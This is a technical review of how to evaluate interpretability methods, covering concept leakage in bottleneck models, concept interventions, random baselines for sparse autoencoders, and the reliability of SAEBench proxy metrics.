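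A model may score well even when it lacks a concept that matters. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a label that is "yes" when at least two of three independent yes/no concepts hold. A model given only two of the concepts can predict the label with certainty when those two agree, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise. Its accuracy is 75 percent and its AUC is 0.875, which many readers would consider good for a model that lacks a third of the relevant concepts.

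When Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on the same task with units for only two of the three concepts, its AUC was 0.999. The two units also carried information about the third concept.

### Extra information in the concept values

Most bottleneck models pass the predictor a number between 0 and 1 for each concept. In an earlier example, a model's value for "smokes" also varied with the patient's living situation. Suppose "smokes" is the only concept in the hospital's model.

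| Patients | Predicted value of "smokes" | Share who return |
|---|---|---|
| 200 smokers who live alone | 0.99 | 80% |
| 200 smokers who live with others | 0.96 | 80% |
| 300 non-smokers who live alone | 0.04 | 80% |
| 300 non-smokers who live with others | 0.01 | 20% |

After rounding, concept accuracy is 100 percent. Smoking status alone allows a label accuracy of at most 62 percent, but predicting a return whenever the unrounded value exceeds 0.02 reaches 80 percent, as much as a model with both true concepts. Both scores look excellent, although the method found only one of the two concepts and that concept's value contains information beyond smoking status.

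Margeloiu and colleagues showed such leakage on the knee x-rays by training models with one clinical concept at a time. A jointly trained model that used only the tenth concept had a typical error of 0.44 in the severity grade, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A predictor given the tenth concept's true value had an error of 0.80. They attributed the leak to joint training, which rewards any value that helps to predict the label.

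Mahinpei and colleagues showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage. They trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits "4" and "5" using images that contained neither, then froze it and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The outputs depend on how far an image lies from the boundary of "is a 4", and this distance differs between a 9 and a 0, for example. Concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked information, and using more of them increased the leakage.

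Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), named two causes of leakage: an incomplete set of concepts and a concept predictor that is too simple. In the hospital example, the leak is worth 18 points because the concept "lives alone" is missing. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a more general reason. A value trained to predict a concept must contain enough information to identify that concept, but ordinary training does not remove other information from the value.

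Rounding the values before they reach the predictor is the obvious remedy. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models whose concepts had nothing to do with the label still predicted it well from probabilities, but rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that a large gap in accuracy between the two versions may mean the concept list needs revising. The gap can be small when the list is reasonably complete. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, it was 0.3 points on the birds and 1.3 on a dataset of 100 everyday categories.

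Even when concept values are rounded to yes or no, accurate labels do not show that the concepts are the true ones. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured a lot of information about the digits, because knowing which side of enough arbitrary boundaries an image is on locates it fairly precisely. A predictor could therefore label images accurately using meaningless concepts.

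### Measuring the leak

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the predicted values ĉ give about the label y once the yes/no concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the one-concept hospital, uncertainty about a return is 0.89 bits per patient given smoking status and 0.72 bits given the model's value as well, so the leakage is 0.17 bits.

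Other measures compare totals. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) speaks of task leakage when a predicted concept carries more information about the label than the true concept does, I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y). In the hospital example this difference is also 0.17 bits. But the two measures part ways when the concept predictions contain errors, because

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ).

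The last term is the information about the label that the model loses by getting the concept wrong. A model that often misjudges smoking but leaks information about the living situation could therefore have a difference of zero. An evaluator who has the true concept values should prefer the conditional measure.

An evaluator cannot measure either quantity directly in a real model, and usually has to train a classifier to predict the label and use its error to estimate the uncertainty. If the classifier is too weak to use the leaked information, the leakage will seem smaller than it is. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested such a measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a tree-based method, was the most reliable. The number of input features and concepts also strongly affected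 leakage, so scores from tasks of different sizes may not be comparable.

A model can also have low task leakage for a bad reason. Skirzyński and colleagues measured task leakage in four types of bottleneck model, each trained once on discovered concepts. The ordinary type scored 0.052, and two more flexible types scored 0.098 and 0.108. The energy-based type scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Extra information in its concept values would not improve its label predictions, and its label accuracy can't be used to judge those values.

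*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive, and that banning it would make models impractical when the concept list is incomplete, as real lists usually are. Without leakage, the label accuracy of the hospital's one-concept model would drop from 80 to 62 percent. The paper's argument is a reasonable one about which model to deploy, but it doesn't make label accuracy better evidence that the true concepts were found, because the extra 18 points come from something other than the named concept.

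### Good reconstruction without the true directions

For sparse autoencoders, the closest equivalent of label accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high value means that the autoencoder has found the true features. They generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

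When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch.

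TopK's success proves that the 3,200 directions could be recovered in 100 dimensions with 20 active at once, so the other three types failed a test that was possible to pass. Working out which directions are active on a single input is very hard. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active directions of strength 1 add noise of about √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 to every reading. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive directions would then have readings above 1, along with only about ten of the active ones. Even someone who knew every true direction could not pick out the active ones from these readings alone. The directions themselves can still be recovered because the noise averages out over many inputs.

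The version with unequal frequencies is harder to judge because no method recovered all the directions, so it is unclear whether full recovery was possible. The most common directions were active in about one sample in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000, which may have been too rarely to learn. All four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

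For some purposes, the failure is also less severe than the low recovery percentages suggest. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common directions, but these account for much of the activity. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Explained variance therefore depends mostly on common directions, much as the hospital's label depends on two concepts out of ten. An evaluator should report recovery separately for common and rare concepts.

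Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types of autoencoder on data from the SynthSAEBench generator, with 20 or 100 active latents. Explained variance and recovery ranked the eight autoencoders in almost the same order. TopK with 100 latents was best on both measures (explained variance 0.947, recovery 0.825), and Matryoshka with 20 was worst (0.773 and 0.309). But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own runs, the Matryoshka type reconstructed badly and matched the true concepts best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged their match score over latents, whereas Korznikov and colleagues seem to have averaged over true directions, and the training settings may also have differed. Explained variance may help rank autoencoders in one experiment and give a misleading ranking in the next, so it can't replace a recovery score.

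### Random baselines on real models

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with handicapped ones. In one baseline the decoder directions stayed at random values and only the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another the encoder stayed random. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for the BatchTopK type on one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

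| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the best single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. Some of the 73,728 latents will track a concept by chance, which is one reason probing is poor at telling autoencoders apart. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. In an automated test of whether descriptions of latents predict their activity, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

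Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders. The conclusion seems right, but calling the baselines "random" understates how much they can learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a true direction at right angles to that point. In the 2,304 dimensions of this layer, nearly every true direction is close to a right angle from a random start, so a soft-frozen latent could pass a match threshold of 0.5. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the maximum to 0.31. This lowered explained variance to 0.69 but causal editing only to 0.68.

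The random decoder and the random encoder are cleaner comparisons, but half of each autoencoder is still trained, so a latent with a random output direction may have learned to respond to a meaningful set of inputs. The fully trained autoencoders also did better more often than the word "match" in the paper's abstract suggests. Across two models and three layers, with three training runs each, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

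Korznikov and colleagues probed with five latents at a time to test whether groups of sparse autoencoder latents, rather than single ones, capture concepts. The fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3 to 8 percent. They add that people label and manipulate latents one at a time, so features that are meaningful only in groups would undermine the main uses of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each metric, over several runs where possible.

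### Correct answers from a wrongly stated rule

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in a prompt, so researchers can ask the same model for predictions and for the concept behind them. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) did this with 48 artificial concepts in *Beyond Prediction*. Each example gave a value of low, medium or high for each of seven or eight attributes, and a concept was a rule such as "attribute 2 is high and attribute 5 is low or medium". Each prompt contained 100 or 200 examples. The researchers verified that these examples ruled out every other rule of the same form, so ambiguous evidence could not explain a wrong answer.

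They tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025, all much weaker than today's best models. The table gives the range of results across the four. The third column is the accuracy of the labels produced by applying the model's own stated rule. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Form of the rule | Accuracy when labelling directly | Accuracy of the stated rule | Rules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
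| All conditions must hold | 72–83% | 52–63% | 0–6% |
| At least one must hold | 69–80% | 50–51% | 0% |
| At least m must hold | 67–73% | 51–53% | 0% |

The models never listed exactly the right attributes. They named between 6.6 and 7.5 on average, nearly all of those available. A list that long makes a bad rule, because almost no example has every attribute on it and almost every example has at least one. The models' stated rules gave the wrong answer to about a third of the test questions that the models had answered correctly when asked directly. The models did much better when Liu and colleagues gave them the correct rule to apply, so their main difficulty was finding it.

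The direct answers were good, but the labels contained no noise, so the true rule would have scored 100 percent. A model could reach 70 or 80 percent by comparing a new example with similar ones in the prompt. A model's internal computation may also have been closer to the true rule than its stated rule was. Liu and colleagues do not establish how the computation and the stated rule are related.

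When the prompt listed the correct attributes, the models still recovered almost none of the rules, except those in which all conditions must hold. When it also gave the correct values, they recovered most rules of the first two forms, but the prompt then contained nearly the whole answer. Adding one wrong value to each attribute lowered recovery in 11 of 12 cases, often to below 20 percent, so the models tended to rely on the prompt's hints more than on its examples.

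Before training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled 64 percent of examples correctly and recovered no rules of the "at least m" form. After training on both labelling and stating rules, it labelled 98 percent of new examples correctly and recovered 97 percent of the rules, and it did about as well on the two forms it had not trained on. After training only to state rules, it recovered 96 percent of them but labelled new examples no better than chance.

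## Why true concepts can predict poorly, and what correcting them shows

A language model that states 96 percent of the rules correctly but labels examples no better than chance has a good concept score and a poor task score. Bottleneck models can show the same pattern. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained several on PartImageNet, a collection of photographs in 158 classes with 40 annotated concepts describing parts of objects. The models that pass yes/no concept values to the label predictor got 98 percent of the concepts right but named the right class only 9 or 10 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for an ordinary network.

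Better detectors would hardly have helped, because a predictor given the true concept values reached only about 12 percent accuracy. Many classes share the same parts, so the concept list does not contain enough information to tell them apart. Models that pass graded concept values instead of yes/no values reached 71 to 75 percent. Since the true concepts support only about 12 percent, most of that accuracy must come from leakage, which is extra information about the class carried in the graded values.

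True concepts can predict poorly for several reasons besides an incomplete list. Detectors make mistakes, and many small ones can add up to a wrong label. Rounding a detector's output to "yes" or "no" discards information about how likely the concept is. Outputs of 0.45 and 0.05 for "smokes" both become "no", though the first patient is much more likely to smoke. A concept can also be true of the inputs but irrelevant to the label, as eye colour presumably is to hospital readmissions. On Yelp, some words that belonged to a concept even lowered label accuracy.

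### Correcting the concepts

To tell these causes apart, an evaluator can replace the predicted concept values with the true ones and measure label accuracy again. Koh and colleagues introduced this test along with the bottleneck model. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

The test connects the two kinds of score by showing how much concept errors lower label accuracy. Before correction, label accuracy depends on both the concept detectors g and the label predictor f. Once every concept is set to its true value, the label accuracy of a strict bottleneck model depends only on f and the list of concepts.

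| Effect of correcting every concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Label accuracy rises to a high level | Detection errors or rounding had held it down |
| Label accuracy stays low | The list is incomplete or irrelevant, or f combines the concepts badly |
| Label accuracy falls | f relied on something in the values other than the concepts |

In the second case, the evaluator can train a new, more flexible predictor on the true values. If that predictor also does poorly, as on PartImageNet, the problem is probably the list.

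Concept accuracy and label accuracy don't predict how a model will respond to having its concepts corrected. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with much more weight on the grade than on the concepts, and giving it the true concepts slightly increased its error. They also compared two forms of f that had similar scores before correction. The small neural network gained more from correction than the linear model, and they could not explain why.

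### Robots whose type follows a known rule

The cartoon robots of Skirzyński and colleagues make it possible to trace each loss to its cause. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent", and its type depends on eight body parts:

score = 6·(closed mouth) + 6·(round body) + 6·(round head) + 6·(antennae) + 6·(triangular ears) + 8·(pointed feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5.

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2·score). This is close to 0 or 1 for all but 8 percent of robots, so someone who knew all eight parts would be right 99 percent of the time. The robots also differ in hand shape, which doesn't affect their type. A method that discovered hand shape would have found a real property that can't improve its predictions.

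The models see images only 32 pixels wide, in which their detectors recognise knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues trained them with five sets of concepts:

- The rule's own concepts, except elbows, which none of the sets includes. This leaves seven.
- The 12 concepts that annotators would list from a limited sample. The sample contains only six of the ten foot types, so the list has six specific types in place of "pointed feet".
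- The same 12 concepts with labels from CLIP.
- Twelve concepts written by an LLM.
- Twelve single words ranked by CLIP.

They then corrected up to one, three or all of the concepts for each robot whose predicted type seemed likely to change. The table shows the label accuracy of the standard bottleneck model or, for the last three sets, of a variant designed for automatic concept labels. An ordinary black-box network reached 88 percent.

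| Concept set | No correction | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| From a limited sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Limited sample, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Written by an LLM | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

The first row follows almost exactly from the rule. Even the best possible predictor would be right only 93 percent of the time if its inputs included the other seven parts but not elbows. If its knee values were guesses and it still relied on them, its accuracy would be 84 percent. The knee detector therefore explains nearly all of the model's initial shortfall, and one correction per robot is enough for the model to overtake the black box.

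In the second row, the model remains less accurate than the black box even after all the corrections, because correcting the listed concepts cannot add missing ones. The test images contain all ten foot types equally often, so 40 percent of the robots have feet that no listed concept describes. All six foot concepts are correctly "no" for these robots, so the model can't tell whether their feet are pointed. After correction, it classified 77 percent of them correctly, compared with 92 percent of the rest. Under the rule, 77 percent is also the most that anyone could achieve without knowing the shape of the feet or whether the robot has elbows, so the model made good use of the concepts it had.

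The generator is on PyPI, the public Python package index, as concept-benchmark, so evaluators can run the same test on other methods.

### Models that can see past their concepts

Three newer architectures pass image information to the label predictor as well as the listed concepts, so they could in principle recover the missing foot shape. None of them outperformed the black box on the second concept set after true corrections, and each failed for a different reason.

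The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a short vector instead of one number. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet, and it recovered the foot shape with 99 percent accuracy. But a classifier trained on the familiar feet was only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar feet couldn't use reliably.

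The probabilistic type (ProbCBM) replaces a corrected concept's vector with one for "present" or "absent". It learns these two vectors to match its detector. The detector can't recognise knees, so the two vectors for knees are nearly identical. A correction therefore removes whatever image information the old vector carried and adds almost nothing. Label accuracy fell from 86.1 to 83.3 percent with up to three corrections, and returned to 86.1 only when all the concepts were corrected.

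The energy-based type (ECBM) uses the same encoding of the image to detect the concepts and predict the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept part of the training objective, its label accuracy before correction rose by about 8 points in four runs. Learning an incomplete set of concepts had made the encoding worse for predicting the label.

### Giving a model its own answers

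With the three automated concept sets, correcting concepts to their true values made the standard model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own predictions, rounded to "yes" or "no". For example, they entered "yes" for a value of 0.93 and "no" for 0.2. Rounding removes the exact value but keeps the model's prediction of whether the concept is present.

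In the hospital model, the exact values for "smokes" also indicated who lives alone. Replacing those values with the model's own rounded answers lowers label accuracy from 80 to 62 percent. Replacing them with the true answers has the same effect, because the rounded answers were all correct. The loss must come from removing the extra information in the exact values, since the concepts themselves didn't change.

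The next table gives the change in label accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots that received corrections.

| Concept set | Standard model, own answers | Standard model, true answers | CEM, own answers | CEM, true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| From a limited sample | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Limited sample, labels from CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
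| Written by an LLM | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

The zeros are automatic because, with the first two concept sets, the standard model already passes only yes or no to its predictor. The CEM's results show why an evaluator needs to test both the model's own answers and the true ones. With the rule's concepts, using its own answers lowered the CEM's accuracy by 16.4 points, so a drop alone does not distinguish the automated concept sets. But using the true answers raised its accuracy by 18.0 points, a difference of 34.4 points between the two tests. With the LLM's concepts, that difference was only 1.4 points.

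Leakage is the most likely explanation for the drops. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty in a detector's scores, but true answers resolve that uncertainty and should more than make up for the loss. A more serious alternative is that the overwritten values are unusual inputs for f. In the variant for automatic labels, a correction sets the concept's score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values, and f may predict poorly from a set of such extreme scores even if nothing leaked. Retraining f on rounded values would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, the unusual inputs caused the drops.

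The same pattern appeared on real images. In a test with 25 species of birds, a model trained on human annotations started at 39.6 percent and reached 70.6 after all its concepts were corrected. A model with automatic concept labels started higher, at 84.8 percent, but fell to 44.5 after correction. These results come from one training run, but a smaller comparison on skin lesions, with several runs, also favoured the human annotations. Correcting all the concepts in that comparison added 14.8 points with the clinicians' concepts and took away 0.9 with the automatic ones.

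### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

Real corrections come from people or models that make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who is right 80 percent of the time on every concept, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small LLM from 2025 that received a sharper image of each robot. The LLM was also right about 80 percent of the time. Over the first two concept sets, the expert's corrections gave the standard model 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, while the LLM's gave it only 11 percent.

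The LLM's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it was right half the time. Knees are also the concept that most often needs correcting, because the model's detector fails on them. They are only one of the seven concepts in an average over concepts, but nearly all of the possible gain depends on them. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the results swapped too. With the rule's concepts and up to one correction, the expert's result fell from 88.6 to 84.0 percent and the LLM's rose from 83.9 to 88.5. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed the result by at most 1.2 points.

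More corrections can also lower accuracy when the corrector is less accurate than the detector. The expert's corrections raised accuracy to 88.6 percent when limited to one per robot, but only to 86.0 percent when all were applied, probably because the expert also overwrote parts that the detectors had identified correctly. An evaluator should therefore weight a corrector's accuracy by how often the method queries each concept, or at least report accuracy separately for each concept.

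### A wrong constraint that looks like an improvement

Practitioners sometimes restrict the weights in f to match what they believe about the task. Both types of robot can have knees, so a practitioner might forbid a negative weight on knees. The true weight is negative, so the constraint pushes the learned weight to zero.

This barely affects accuracy when f learns from true concept values (91.5 percent, compared with 93.0 without the constraint). On images it raises accuracy before correction, because ignoring knees is better than relying on a detector that performs at about chance. But correcting every concept adds only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ends up more accurate. An evaluator who compared label accuracy without corrections would choose the model that ignores a true concept.

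Rare outcomes can mislead in a similar way. In a second version of the task, 87.5 percent of the robots are Glorps. With the rule's concepts, the standard model began at 83.9 percent, which is worse than always answering "Glorp", and reached 97.3 percent after correction. The probabilistic model began at 87.5 percent by answering "Glorp" every time, and one correction per robot did not change that.

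### Small errors on a Sudoku board

Detection errors do the most damage when the label depends on many concepts at once. The second benchmark asks whether a completed 9-by-9 Sudoku board is valid, meaning that every row, column and block contains each digit exactly once. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and a board is valid only if all of them hold. If a detector is wrong about each concept independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error is

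1 − (1 − e)^27.

The chance of at least one wrong concept is 24 percent when e is 0.01 and 56 percent when e is 0.03. One wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid, so a model with 97 percent concept accuracy could misjudge more than half of the valid boards.

Skirzyński and colleagues rendered the boards, with handwritten digits, at two resolutions and measured the errors of the standard model.

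| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concepts detected correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25% | 59% |

With these concept error rates, the formula predicts that 50 and 89 percent of boards contain an error. The real shares are lower because the errors are not independent. One misread digit can cause errors in a row, a column and a block at once. Applying the same formula to the 81 digits gives 22 and 59 percent, much closer to the real shares. Average concept accuracy doesn't determine the share of inputs with at least one wrong concept, so an evaluator should measure that share directly.

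How much the errors matter also depends on the rule. A model trained on the bird photographs gets about four of its 112 concepts wrong per bird and still names the right species 74 percent of the time, because many combinations of attributes point to the same species. But when Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped 40 percent of the concept labels in the training data, concept accuracy fell from 96.5 to 85.4 percent and species accuracy fell from 74.3 to 4.0 percent.

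The average again hid most of the damage. About 23 percent of the concepts fell to an average accuracy of 39.6 percent, while the others stayed at 98.6 percent. Correcting every concept then restored label accuracy to only 53.1 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for a model trained on clean labels, because correcting concepts doesn't change the weights in f, which had shifted away from the informative concepts.

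### True values that leave the predictor unsure

The Sudoku benchmark measures how much checking a model can take over from people. A model must be right on 99 percent of the boards it labels, and it passes the boards it doesn't label to a person. At the higher resolution, the standard bottleneck model labelled 80 percent of the boards without help, and the black box labelled 3 percent. At the lower resolution, the bottleneck model's share fell to 59 percent.

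A person can then verify individual rows, columns and blocks of a deferred board instead of the whole board. Skirzyński and colleagues define work saved as the share of boards that the model labels minus the share of concepts that the person verifies. At the higher resolution, work saved rose from 79.8 to 81.9 percent when the person could verify up to three concepts per deferred board, but fell to 74.5 percent when the person could verify all of them.

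The extra checks were wasted because 42 percent of the deferred boards stayed deferred even with every concept set to its true value. The concepts are complete, relevant and correct here, so the remaining fault lies in f, which adds up weighted concepts. A board with 25 satisfied conditions and two broken ones therefore still gets an 89 percent probability of being valid. Replacing the learned f with the known rule would remove this uncertainty. It also protects against bad labels. When 30 percent of the training labels were wrong, a bottleneck model with the rule built in lost no accuracy, one with a learned f lost about 5 points, and the black box lost about 20.

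### Partial corrections

Few users will check every concept, so label accuracy after a few corrections often matters more than the final score. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that models with yes/no concepts reach high accuracy once most concepts are corrected, but they start far lower than its own models and improve slowly over the first few corrections.

Correcting only some of the concepts can make a prediction worse. Suppose f adds two concept values, and the right total for a patient is 1 because the first concept is present and the second is absent. A model that gets both concepts wrong also has a total of 1, so its prediction is right. Correcting only the first concept raises the total to 2 and makes the prediction wrong. Correcting the second as well brings the total back to 1.

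Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens on the bird photographs. Their models used 50 of the 312 available attributes plus an unrestricted channel for other image information. They trained some of these models to predict well once all 50 attributes were correct, and in those models full correction reduced the prediction loss slightly. But when they corrected the attributes in random order, the loss rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2 percent of the orders. They counted any increase as harmful, and the harm was usually small, with the worst increase averaging 0.0054. Adding a training penalty on harmful steps reduced the share to 51.4 percent. The harm tended to be greater when the chosen attributes left more of the label unexplained.

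Leakage doesn't always stop a model from responding to corrections. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a strict bottleneck model with 22 bird concepts named 47.6 percent of the species correctly, while a leaky model with the same concepts named 73.3 percent. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and both improved with corrections. Some other leaky models hardly responded to corrections when they had 22 concepts, but did respond when the concept set was complete.

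The same paper also shows that a good response to corrections does not prove that a model has recovered the concepts. In one experiment, 22 neurons in an ordinary network were overwritten with true concept values during part of the training, but were never trained to detect the concepts. The finished network improved when it received true values, much as a bottleneck model does. The overwriting had trained f to use true concept values, but g still predicted them much less accurately than the strict bottleneck model did, with an average AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.94.

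## Checking whether a task score can stand in for concept recovery

The AUCs used to identify the overwritten network came from annotated photographs. Most real networks lack such annotations, so researchers rely on proxy metrics. Before trusting a proxy, an evaluator can compute it for features whose quality is known.

Suppose a team simulates a hospital with ten true concepts and builds six sets of features. One set, the oracle, contains all ten concepts, and another consists of random codes.

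| Feature set | Concept recall | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 of 10 | 79% |
| A | 8 of 10 | 81% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 74% |
| D | 2 of 10 | 76% |
| Random codes | 0 of 10 | 60% |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the two columns agree on the order of the sets. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders. With n sets, and d the difference between a set's two ranks,

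ρ = 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)).

The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. The oracle ranks only third on label accuracy, even though this correlation seems encouraging. Anyone who chose the set with the highest accuracy would pick one that lacks two concepts over a perfect set. An evaluator should therefore check the oracle's rank as well as the correlation.

### How the SAEBench scores work

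*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the standard collection of proxies for sparse autoencoders. Its eight metrics include reconstruction, feature absorption, and five others meant to show whether latents capture separate, meaningful concepts.

For sparse probing, the program averages each latent's activity over a text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without a concept such as "is in French", and trains a logistic regression on those k. The score is the regression's accuracy on new texts. A later version, sae-probes, replaces the original five datasets with the 113 from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025).

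Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a person could remove an unwanted concept from a classifier.

1. The program trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can rely on gender as well as profession.
2. It finds the N latents most closely tied to gender.
3. It sets those latents to zero and tests the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated.

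The score is

SCR = (A_removed − A_biased)/(A_clean − A_biased),

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, the same classifier before it, and a classifier trained directly on profession. If they are 74, 65 and 95 percent, the score is 9/30, or 0.30.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this to several classes. The program trains one classifier per profession, sets to zero the N latents most important for one profession, and measures how much accuracy every classifier loses. The score is the average loss for the targeted profession minus the average loss for the others. If removing the "dentist" latents costs the dentist classifier 20 points and the others 4, the score is 0.16. (The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, so anyone who reimplements it should follow the description.)

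Automated interpretation, introduced earlier, tests a latent's description by having an LLM predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. Four of them do, and the other ten are drawn at random from the rest of the text. If none of the ten activates the latent, an LLM that always answers "no" is right 71 percent of the time, so the test's baseline accuracy is high.

RAVEL is a causal-editing test like the one described earlier. The program encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo", then uses a learned mask to choose which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The cause score measures how often the model then outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, and the isolation score measures how often it still outputs French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of the two, so an edit with no effect would get 0.5.

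Karvonen and colleagues used the collection to compare more than 200 autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations less well than some other types. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretation generally improved, while SCR fell for most types. The choice of proxy can therefore affect which type ranks first and whether a larger dictionary seems better.

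### Five properties and the noise between runs

In May 2026, Chanin audited these proxies in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, using five properties that a good proxy should have:

1. It rises with true quality wherever true quality is known.
2. It improves as an autoencoder trains.
3. It barely changes when someone reruns it on the same autoencoder with a different random seed.
4. It differs between autoencoders by much more than it fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints of one training run.
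5. It ranks autoencoders the same way under settings that should be interchangeable, such as the number of latents removed.

For the third property, Chanin scored the same autoencoder, which has about 65,000 latents, five times. Since the autoencoder didn't change, all the variation in the scores comes from the metric.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
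| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
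| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

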